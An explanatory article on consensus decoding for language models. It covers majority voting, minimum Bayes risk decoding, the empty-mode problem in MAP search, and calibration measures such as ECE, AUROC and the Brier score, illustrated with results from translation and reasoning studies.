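# Choosing answers by agreement: does consensus decoding make language models more truthful and better calibrated?

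## What does it mean to choose an answer by agreement?

Consensus decoding is a family of methods in which a program runs a language model many times on the same question, compares the outputs and returns the one that agrees most with the rest. In machine translation, this is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which picks the candidate most similar on average to the others. In reasoning and question answering, it is called self-consistency or majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. Both need a model that gives different outputs to the same prompt.

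### From probabilities to a string

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole output gives the probability of the complete string:

$$P(abc \mid \text{prompt}) = P(a \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(b \mid \text{prompt}, a) \times P(c \mid \text{prompt}, a, b)$$

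Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the tokens of a three-token output, and the vertical bar means "given". A longer output adds one factor for each extra token. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible strings, though it is far too large to write out. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the number of possible hundred-token texts as roughly 10^470.

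Decoding produces a text from this distribution. The most direct method is to sample, which means drawing the first token at random according to its probability, appending it, recomputing the probabilities for the next token, and repeating until a special end marker comes up. Sampling one token at a time still produces each complete string with exactly its probability under the distribution, so a string with probability 0.36 turns up in about 36 of every 100 samples.

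Temperature is a setting that changes the model's token probabilities before each draw. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. At temperature 1 these probabilities don't change. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperatures near zero, the model picks Canberra almost every time.

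The longer the output, the more likely plain sampling is to pick an implausible token. If such tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as in Aboulalaâ's illustration, a 500-token output will almost certainly contain at least one, and the text after it builds on the mistake. Many systems therefore exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. The usual method, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95.

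Greedy decoding is deterministic and takes the most probable token at every step, but it does not always produce the most probable string. Suppose the model opens its reply with "The" (probability 0.6) or "Canberra" (0.4). After "The" it has two equally likely ways to finish, so each of those complete replies has probability 0.3. After "Canberra" it stops at once with probability 0.9, so the one-word reply has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding chooses "The" and therefore produces a less probable string. Beam search keeps several partial strings, extends each by one token and retains the most probable few. In this example, a beam search that keeps two strings would retain both openings after the first step and then select the one-word reply.

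Greedy decoding and beam search both attempt maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, which aims to find the single most probable string, the mode of the distribution over strings. Eikema and Aziz (2020) point out in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that sampling explores the distribution but is not a rule for choosing an output, so we shouldn't expect one random draw to be a good final answer. In their translation experiments, a single sample scored below beam search on average. Consensus methods use the samples as evidence and add a rule for choosing among them.

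According to Aboulalaâ, beam search has disappeared from conversational systems, and the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set temperature to 1.0 by default. Some newer models no longer let developers change it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, a guide to an older model, says that temperature and token probabilities are available only when reasoning effort is set to "none". These limits make agreement attractive in practice, because counting how often repeated outputs match requires only the text.

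### Six out of ten

Suppose a program asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Six replies give Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The wording may differ ("Canberra", "It's Canberra, not Sydney"), but the program counts only the answer in each reply. It returns Canberra, with a vote share of 0.6. Voting is meant to help in two ways. Mistakes should be spread over different wrong answers, so that the right answer gets the most votes, and a 6–3–1 split should signal more doubt than a unanimous vote.

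That hope contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for the others.

1. **Accuracy:** the majority answer is right more often than the answer the model would otherwise have given, from a single sample or from greedy decoding.
2. **Ranking:** answers with a high vote share are right more often than answers with a low one.
3. **Probability:** the vote share *is* the chance of being right, so that answers with six votes out of ten are right 60% of the time.

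Voting can greatly improve accuracy even when the vote share is a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model answers each question on a test correctly with probability 0.6. A single sample per question scores about 60%. With enough samples per question, the majority answer is right nearly every time, but the vote share stays near 0.6, so it understates the chance of being right by about 40 points. Voting favors the model's most likely answer, so it lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong. If the model instead gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right answer with probability 0.4, a single sample scores about 40%, while the majority answer is almost never right.

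More samples do not help with the probability claim either. Ten samples give a rough estimate of the model's probability for an answer. If the true figure is 0.6, the vote share has a standard error of about 0.15. A thousand samples would give a precise estimate, but it would still be of the model's probability of *producing* Canberra. Temperature changes that probability without adding any knowledge. In the example above, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the expected vote share for Canberra from 60% to 78%. At temperatures close to zero, the samples agree on every question, including those the model gets wrong.

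In real models, the ranking claim can hold when the probability claim fails. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 members of a graduate computer science cohort, who drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The ranking claim held weakly. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but it ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The probability claim failed badly for the largest model, whose average vote share on GPQA was 0.89 although its majority answer was right 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had a lower average vote share (0.82) and was right slightly more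 often (52%). Ding took the accuracy claim from earlier work and did not test it. The main audit also did not cover models trained to reason before answering.

### Right, faithful, honest

"Truthful" can also mean several things. *Factual accuracy* means that a statement matches the world. *Faithfulness* means that an output matches its source text, such as the document being summarized or translated. If a German article says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a faithful English translation says so too. A translator who changes it to Canberra makes the translation accurate but unfaithful. *Honesty* means that a speaker says what they believe. A schoolchild who writes "Sydney" because they believe it is the capital is being honest, even though the answer is wrong.

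Honesty is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what should count as the model's belief. One crude stand-in is the model's most probable answer. By that standard, a majority vote is honest almost by construction, since it tends to return that answer, whether or not the answer is true.

Agreement among a model's samples may not be evidence that an answer is true, because of how the model is trained. It learns to give high probability to text that is typical of its training data, and as Aboulalaâ stresses, nothing in that objective refers to the world. If a misconception is common enough in the data, the model will reproduce it in sample after sample. Agreement among ten samples from one model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent witnesses.

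### Scoring a confidence score

Testing the ranking and probability claims requires only a confidence score for each answer, here the vote share, and a judgment of whether the answer was right. A score has good *calibration* when answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

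The most common measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take an invented test of 100 questions on which only three vote shares occur.

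| Vote share | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 0.66 | | **ECE = 0.15** |

The vote share exceeds accuracy in every row, by 15 points on average, and unanimous answers account for most of the gap. The choice of bins affects the measured gap, because overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out when a wide bin combines them.

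*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) tests the ranking claim. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented test has 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones, which makes 2,244 pairs. The right answer has the higher vote share in 1,176 of them and ties in 712, for an AUROC of 0.68.

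A useful ranking allows *selective prediction*, which means answering only when confidence is high enough. Answering all 100 questions gives 66% accuracy. Dropping the 20 answers with a vote share of 0.5 raises it to 72.5%, and keeping only the 50 unanimous answers raises it to 80%. A risk–coverage curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the error rate among the answers kept against the fraction kept.

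A confidence score can have either property without the other. Suppose a model answers ten questions, with a vote share of 0.9 on the six it gets right and 0.8 on the four it gets wrong. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 0.85 removes all the errors. But the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, which is very poor. Anybody who read "0.8" as a four-in-five chance of being right would find that every answer with that score was wrong. Conversely, giving all 100 answers in the table a confidence of 0.66 lowers ECE to zero but also lowers AUROC to 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, reports both kinds of measure for this reason.

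The *Brier score* responds to both failures. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The vote shares in the table score 0.225. The constant 0.66 scores slightly better, at 0.224, even though it gives no indication of which answers to trust. *VOLTA* (2026), a study of calibration methods, uses a standard decomposition of the score that explains the near-tie. Applied to the vote shares here, it takes the difficulty of the data (0.224), subtracts a reward for separating good answers from bad (0.024), and adds a penalty for miscalibration (0.025), so their overconfidence slightly outweighs the benefit of their ranking.

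That loss can be recovered using some questions with known answers. On this test, relabelling the vote shares 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 as 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 brings ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.200. AUROC stays at 0.68 because the relabelling doesn't change the order of the answers. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) relies on the same property when it rescales confidence scores before judging their calibration. Relabelling that preserves the order can't improve a poor ranking. If right and wrong answers get the same vote share, telling them apart requires information from outside the vote.

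## Why can a model's most probable output be a bad one?

The simplest way to use a probability distribution over strings is to return the most probable one. For years, neural machine translation systems approximated this with beam search. A wider beam finds more probable strings, but past a modest width the translations get worse, a problem researchers call the beam search curse. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022), translation quality peaked at a beam width of four and then fell steeply as the beam widened.

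### The empty translation

Beam search can miss the most probable string, so Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds it. The program first runs beam search and records the probability of the result. It then works through all possible continuations, abandoning any partial string that is already less probable than the best complete string found so far. It can safely do this because every added token multiplies a string's probability by a number below one, so a partial string can only become less probable as it grows. The best complete string at the end is the mode.

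A Transformer, the neural network design that most language models still use, translated 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU, the quality score below, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
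| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the most probable translation (the mode) was the empty string, which is an end marker with nothing before it. Beam search had been giving good translations because it failed to find the mode. In three other systems, with different designs or more parameters, the mode was empty for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences.

The problem was worst for long sentences, and above 40 tokens the most probable translation was almost always empty. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 as the first token, and a good translation consists of tokens with probability 0.8 each. A 20-token translation then has probability 0.8^20, or about 0.012, which is well above that of the empty string. A 40-token translation has probability 0.00013, which is below it. The empty translation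 can therefore be the most probable output with a probability of only one in a thousand, because no single full translation is more probable.

Two obvious fixes helped only partly. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were not much longer than that minimum. Dividing the log-probability by the length, a common correction, brought the lengths back to normal. But it also made exact search slower, and on the half of the test set where the search finished, exact search with the correction scored slightly below beam search without it (36.4 BLEU against 37.0). Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model and concluded that such systems depended on making the right number of search errors.

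### What a thousand samples look like

Eikema and Aziz mainly blame the decision to look for the mode at all. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions. The German models were trained on about 5.9 million sentence pairs, and the others on very few. For each input, the researchers drew 1,000 sample translations and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. They did this for held-out sentences from the same collection as the training data and for separate test sets. Each range below runs from the lowest model's result to the highest.

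| | Held-out text, all models | Test text, German | Test text, Sinhala and Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability covered by 1,000 samples | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Inputs for which all 1,000 samples differed | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
| Inputs for which the beam search output was among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

In the last column, a thousand samples covered less than 1% of the distribution. More than 90% of the time, they did not include the translation that beam search would have returned. The empty string was also rare. On test text, it appeared at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of inputs, and for those inputs it appeared about 1.2 times per thousand samples.

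The most probable string can still be very unusual. Aboulalaâ illustrates this with repeated draws that give A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise. Over 100 draws, the most probable sequence is all As, but it occurs only about twice in ten billion attempts. Nearly all sequences drawn this way contain roughly 80 As, because there are vastly more such sequences, even though each is far less probable than the all-A sequence.

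If the mode is so unrepresentative, we can infer little about the rest of the distribution from a bad mode. Eikema and Aziz therefore compared samples and beam search outputs with human translations on length, word frequencies and word order. The samples mostly resembled the human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter and followed the patterns of the training data less closely. The samples also included good translations. The best of 30, judged against a human reference, beat beam search for all six models on the test sets. A real system has no reference, so Eikema and Aziz tried MBR decoding, which compares each sample with the other samples instead.

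The evidence against the mode is strong, but it doesn't show that the model itself is sound. The Sinhala and Nepali distributions were much flatter on test text than on held-out text, largely because the test text was less familiar to the models. A translator who knew both languages well would not become so uncertain. The best of 30 samples was good, but the average one could be poor. From English into German, single samples scored 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference, while beam search scored 34.9.

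### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

According to *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023), even a perfect model's most probable output might be bad, because a tiny amount of noise in the training data is enough to cause this.

Suppose an input has *N* good outputs, all equally likely, but a fraction ε of the training examples are replaced by one of *M* bad outputs, also equally likely. A model that learns this mixture perfectly gives each good output probability (1 − ε)/*N* and each bad one ε/*M*. The mode is bad when

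$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad \varepsilon > \frac{M}{M+N}$$

If a short sentence has 20 equally likely good translations and ten equally likely bad ones, a perfect model's most probable output stays good until a third (10/30) of the data is noise. With 1,000 good translations, that threshold falls to about 1%. A scientific abstract might be written in 2^100 acceptable ways, which lowers the threshold to about 7.9 × 10^−30. One bad example in a trillion is far above that threshold, so searching for the most probable abstract would return a bad one every time, even though sampling from the same model would produce one only about once in a trillion draws.

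A bad output can be the most probable one because a good reply's probability is split among all the ways of writing it, while an empty reply or a copy of the prompt has only one form.

Sampling has the opposite weakness of reproducing frequent errors. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a set of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A typical sample from a perfect model of these stories contains ten misspellings, and only about one in 38,000 (0.9^100) contains none. The mode has no misspellings, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than in any particular wrong way. Searching for the mode therefore removes frequent errors that take many forms, but it can select a rare error if that error is always the same.

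Yoshida and colleagues then ran exact search on larger models than anyone had tried before. They tested LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to predict text, and Alpaca and Guanaco, versions that other groups fine-tuned to follow instructions. Across 1,000 instructions, the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Fine-tuning on complete replies helped, but some of the non-empty outputs were also bad. Alpaca's most probable output was a placeholder for "no output" on 46 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

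One result from their translation model supports the noise account. As source sentences got longer, the probability of an empty translation fell, but the mode was empty more often because the probability of any single good translation fell even faster. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short, clean stories gave an empty ending a probability of four or five in ten thousand, and the mode was still empty for 28.7% of stories. Yoshida and colleagues attributed this to the model.

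They also searched for the most probable output of a fixed length, which they call a length-conditional mode, and found that nearly all such outputs were fluent and relevant, provided that the length left enough room for a sentence. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable output overall was the empty string, with a probability of about 0.0004. The most probable 12-token translation had a probability of about 0.00007 and read "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Stahlberg and Byrne had earlier found some evidence of this. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly above beam search at 37.0.

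Neither result provides a practical decoder, since a real system doesn't know the right length in advance, and Yoshida and colleagues could run exact search only on outputs of up to 12 tokens. For longer outputs, they steered LLaMA's beam search with a classifier trained to recognize poor replies. Human raters preferred the steered output 55.0% of the time and the ordinary one 30.5% of the time. The classifier learned from a general quality score, so it probably did more than screen out empty and repetitive text.

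The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both hold that a good distribution can have a bad mode. Eikema and Aziz would stop searching for the mode, while Yoshida and colleagues would exclude degenerate outputs and search for the mode of the rest.

### Short answers and long ones

*MAP's not dead yet* reports that most of the prompts on which LLaMA's mode was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the prompts with empty modes were generally much more open-ended than the others. The noise calculation predicts this pattern, because a question with only a few acceptable replies can tolerate a lot of noise.

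Experiments on other tasks with few acceptable outputs support this. Stahlberg and colleagues trained the same kind of network to translate and to correct grammar. A sentence has many translations but usually only a few sensible corrections. In the grammar task, wider beams did no harm, and a beam wider than ten always found the mode. The model gave its most probable correction a probability of 40% on average. In translation, even a thousand beam search outputs together rarely covered half of the total probability.

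Word inflection is even more constrained, since a word usually has just one genitive plural. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) tested inflection across 90 languages and found that a Transformer's mode was never empty. Greedy decoding got 90.34% of the forms right and exact search got 90.37%. The results also suggest that too little training data is a second cause of bad modes. A different type of model, trained on 56 examples from the West African language Zarma, had an empty mode for 81% of the test words.

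The case against the mode is strongest for long, open outputs such as essays, summaries and translations of long sentences. It is much weaker for a question like "What is the capital of Australia?", where the most probable string will probably name a city, though possibly the wrong one. None of these experiments measured whether the most probable outputs for factual questions were true. The most probable string also need not contain the most probable answer, because different wordings of one answer divide its probability. To beat greedy decoding on short factual questions, though, voting will have to correct wrong answers, since there are few empty ones to avoid.

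### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Reasoning models blur this distinction because they write a long chain of reasoning before answering, so even a question with a one-word answer has a long, open output. Exact search over thousands of tokens is infeasible, and commercial interfaces mostly don't provide the probabilities it would need. We therefore know about the modes of recent models only from methods that favor probable strings without finding the most probable one.

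Greedy decoding, the crudest of these methods, often sends reasoning models into loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. QwQ-32B looped in only 4%, but a small model trained on its reasoning looped in 30%.

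Part of their explanation applies the earlier noise calculation to a single step. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training data continue with the correct next step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. A weak model may be unable to tell which of five possible steps is correct, so the best it can do is split the 70% evenly and give each step 14%. Restating the fact still has 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it, and may get stuck in a loop by choosing it again at each similar point. Higher temperatures break the loops, but the small models' responses are still longer than those of the model they learned from, because the correct step remains too improbable.

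Qwen, Alibaba's model team, warns against using greedy decoding in Qwen3's thinking mode because it can cause "endless repetitions", and recommends a temperature of 0.6. Recommended temperatures for reasoning models are usually between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

Loops are evidence against greedy decoding, but in a long output greedy decoding can end up far from the mode. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested a method closer to a real search for the mode. Three instruction-tuned models of seven or eight billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. At each reasoning step, the program generated several continuations and kept those the model gave the highest average token probability. With a beam width of four, accuracy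 fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and stayed flat for Qwen. When a separately trained model scored the steps instead, the same search raised accuracy by between 3.4 and 8.9 points.

Their explanation is a kind of winner's curse. If the scores are noisy, the highest of many is likely to belong to a step whose score was raised by noise. They estimate that with a beam of width four, which chooses from 16 candidates at a time, search reliably helps only when a correct step is better than the wrong ones by about 2.3 times the standard deviation of the noise. The model's own probabilities don't separate right steps from wrong ones that clearly.

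However, *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives good evidence that favoring probable strings can greatly improve reasoning. Its method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete string to a power α and rescales the results, so that α = 1 is ordinary sampling and a very large α almost always gives the most probable string. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the distribution for each token without regard to what follows. In the earlier example of replies about Australia, the one-word reply "Canberra" was the most probable string at 0.36, ahead of two replies beginning with "The" at 0.30 each. Squaring the string probabilities raises the one-word reply to about 0.42. A temperature of 0.5, which squares the token probabilities before rescaling, lowers it to about 0.30, because "The" is the more probable first token.

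There are too many possible strings to list and rescale, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in the text, regenerates everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version depending largely on how probable the old and new versions are. This takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% the same model reached after reinforcement learning. A lower temperature alone gave 69.0%, so most of the improvement came from avoiding improbable tokens.

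Two of the three models Karan and Du tested were base models, without instruction tuning, and may simply have had a lot of scattered error to remove, as in the story full of misspellings. But the instruction-tuned Phi-3.5-mini also improved, from 40.0% to 50.8% on MATH500 and from 21.3% to 73.2% on a programming test. The best setting, though, was intermediate (α = 4), and Karan and Du caution that maximizing probability outright is not necessarily best for reasoning. They also found that after reinforcement learning, the model's responses clustered where the base model's probabilities were highest. Further sharpening may therefore help such a model less.

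Tuning also weakens Eikema and Aziz's argument for trusting samples, which was that they reproduced the statistics of human translations. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested how well three tuned models and their base versions could draw outputs from a specified probability distribution. All three tuned models were further from the target than their base versions, by 0.15 to 0.34 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. This artificial task provides little evidence about translation, but it suggests that a tuned model's samples may not reflect the variety in the text it learned from.

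How much sharpening helps depends on the question. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, tried five values of α on 20 problems from MATH500. One problem needed α = 16 for its best accuracy, another was already perfect at 2, and others peaked in between and then got worse. They also derived the reason. If *P*(α) is the chance that a sample is correct, then

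$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(\alpha)\,\bigl(1-P(\alpha)\bigr)\,\delta(\alpha)$$

where δ(α) is the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones. Sharpening helps as long as correct responses are, on average, the more probable ones. As α grows without limit, only two strings matter: the most probable correct response and the most probable incorrect one.

A model's most probable output can be wrong even on a question the model usually gets right. Suppose ten different chains of reasoning lead to the right answer, each with probability 0.06, and a single chain with probability 0.4 leads to a wrong one. Ordinary samples are right 60% of the time. Squaring the probability of each chain and renormalizing cuts that to about 18%, and always choosing the most probable chain gives the wrong answer every time.

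## How does minimum Bayes risk decoding pick a consensus output?

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding returns the output that is most similar, on average, to the other outputs the model is likely to produce. MAP decoding instead returns the most probable string, even if it is unlike the other likely outputs. An empty translation resembles almost nothing else, so MBR decoding doesn't choose it even when it is the most probable string.

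### The rule and its approximation

Imagine a student who must hand in one translation. An examiner will grade it by its similarity to a reference translation that the student cannot see. Several references are plausible, so the safest choice is a translation that would score well against most of them. MBR decoding works the same way, with the language model's own distribution as the guess about the reference. For an input *x*, the rule is

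$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h} \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, u(h, y)$$

Here *h* is a possible output, *y* is a possible reference, *P*(*y* | *x*) is the model's probability for *y*, and *u* is the utility function, which scores how similar *h* is to *y*. The sum is the expected utility of *h*, and the rule picks the output with the highest sum. The method is called minimum Bayes risk because "risk" in decision theory means expected loss, and maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing risk.

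If the utility function gives 1 to identical strings and 0 to everything else, the expected utility of *h* is its probability, and the rule becomes MAP decoding. MAP decoding is therefore the right choice only if a perfect paraphrase of the reference should score 0.

The idea predates neural translation. Goel and Byrne applied it to speech recognition in 2000, and Kumar and Byrne applied it to statistical translation in 2004. Most later versions took both the possible outputs and the possible references from beam search, according to Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*. That limits the comparison to the most probable strings. In their earlier paper on the inadequacy of the mode, Eikema and Aziz used plain samples instead. Their algorithm has four steps:

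1. Draw *N* samples from the model for the input.
2. Take one sample as the candidate and score it with the utility function against every sample in the pool. In this role the samples are *pseudo-references*, because they stand in for human translations.
3. Average those scores, and repeat for every other candidate.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average.

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(h, y_j)$$

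The formula no longer includes the model's probabilities, but they still affect the result because more probable strings are sampled more often. Duplicates must stay in the pool to preserve this weighting. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) summarizes a variant called model-based MBR, which instead weights each pseudo-reference by its model probability and therefore requires access to those probabilities.

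### Five samples

Suppose we sample a model's summary of an article five times, and the article is about a musician called Green, who left his band in 1970. The utility function is word-overlap F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two strings. Two six-word sentences score 10/12, or 0.83, if they differ in one word, and 0.67 if they differ in two. Two empty strings count as a perfect match.

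| | Candidate | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green left the band in 1970 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | **0.70** |
| 2 | Green quit the band in 1970 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Green left the group in 1970 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 4 | Green left the band in 1980 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 5 | (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

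All five strings differ, so counting exact matches gives a five-way tie, which the average utilities break. The first sentence wins because the other sentences each differ from it by one word but from each other by two. The empty string gets its 0.20 entirely from matching itself. Self-comparison adds the same amount to every candidate here, so leaving it out would not change the winner.

The utility function determines which differences matter, and this one doesn't distinguish factual errors from changes in wording. Replacing "1970" with "1980" lowers the score no more than replacing "left" with "quit", because each changes one word. If the first sentence had not been among the samples, the other three would have tied at 0.58, even though two of them give the right year.

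The score can also depend on which string is used as the reference. Suppose the utility were the share of the candidate's words that appear in the pseudo-reference. The one-word output "Green" would then score 1 against all four sentences and beat every complete sentence. If the utility were instead the share of the pseudo-reference's words that appear in the candidate, "Green" would score only 1/6. F1 avoids this problem because swapping the two strings doesn't change the score, but swapping them can change the score under BLEU and the neural metric COMET. Sakai and colleagues tested ways of combining the two directions and found that the effect of each depended mainly on the metric, with similar patterns across tasks.

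### Thirty samples against beam search

Eikema and Aziz first tried the algorithm on their six translation models, with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR as the utility function. They also used METEOR to grade the results against human references. The last column below shows an upper limit for any method that chooses among the same 30 samples.

| METEOR | Single sample | Beam search | MBR | Best of 30, chosen with the human reference |
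|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out text, German | 18.6 | 23.1 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| Held-out text, Sinhala and Nepali | 29.5 | 32.6 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
| Test text, German | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Test text, Sinhala and Nepali | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

MBR decoding did far better than returning one random sample. It also did better than beam search for the languages with little training data, though not consistently, and worse for German. On test text, MBR scored 3.6 points higher than beam search when translating into Nepali and 4.5 points higher into Sinhala, but 0.6 and 0.7 points lower when translating those languages into English.

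The comparison also favored MBR in two ways. MBR selected translations by the same metric used to grade them, and the beam search models were trained without label smoothing, a common adjustment that discourages extreme probabilities. With label smoothing, beam search scored 25.9 on the Sinhala and Nepali test text, almost the same as MBR's 26.0. The result was promising for a crude version of MBR, but not yet a reason to replace beam search.

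In their 2021 paper, Eikema and Aziz raised the number of samples from 30 to 405 when translating between English and German, Romanian and Nepali. The utility function was BEER, another automatic metric. Translations improved steadily as the pool grew, and BLEU rose at a similar rate to BEER, so the gains did not come only from quirks of BEER. MBR decoding therefore showed no equivalent of the beam search curse.

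### Neural metrics and human raters

The next improvement came from changing the utility function. METEOR, BLEU and chrF reward shared words or characters, so they favor the most common wording. Newer metrics are neural networks trained on human quality ratings, so they can score a good translation highly even when it uses different words from the reference. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to use such a metric, BLEURT, for MBR decoding.

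They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a model with 375 million parameters and hired professional translators to mark the errors in the output. A major error added 5 points to the score and most minor errors added 1, so lower scores are better.

| Error score per sentence | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.139 | 0.380 |
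| MBR with YiSi (overlap of word embeddings) | 2.445 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 1.571 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 1.661 | 0.272 |

BLEURT gave the best results in both directions, though only the improvements into German were statistically significant. In that direction, BLEURT version 0.2 cut major errors caused by terms that didn't fit the context from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7. It still fell well short of a human translation, which scored 0.388.

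The BLEURT choices were also much less probable under the model, and their BLEU score fell from 34.3 to 25.4. An example from the study suggests why this need not be a bad sign. In a German sentence, an outbreak came "mit Ansage", an idiom for something people could see coming. Beam search translated the idiom literally as "with announcement". The human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", to which the model gave far lower probabilities.

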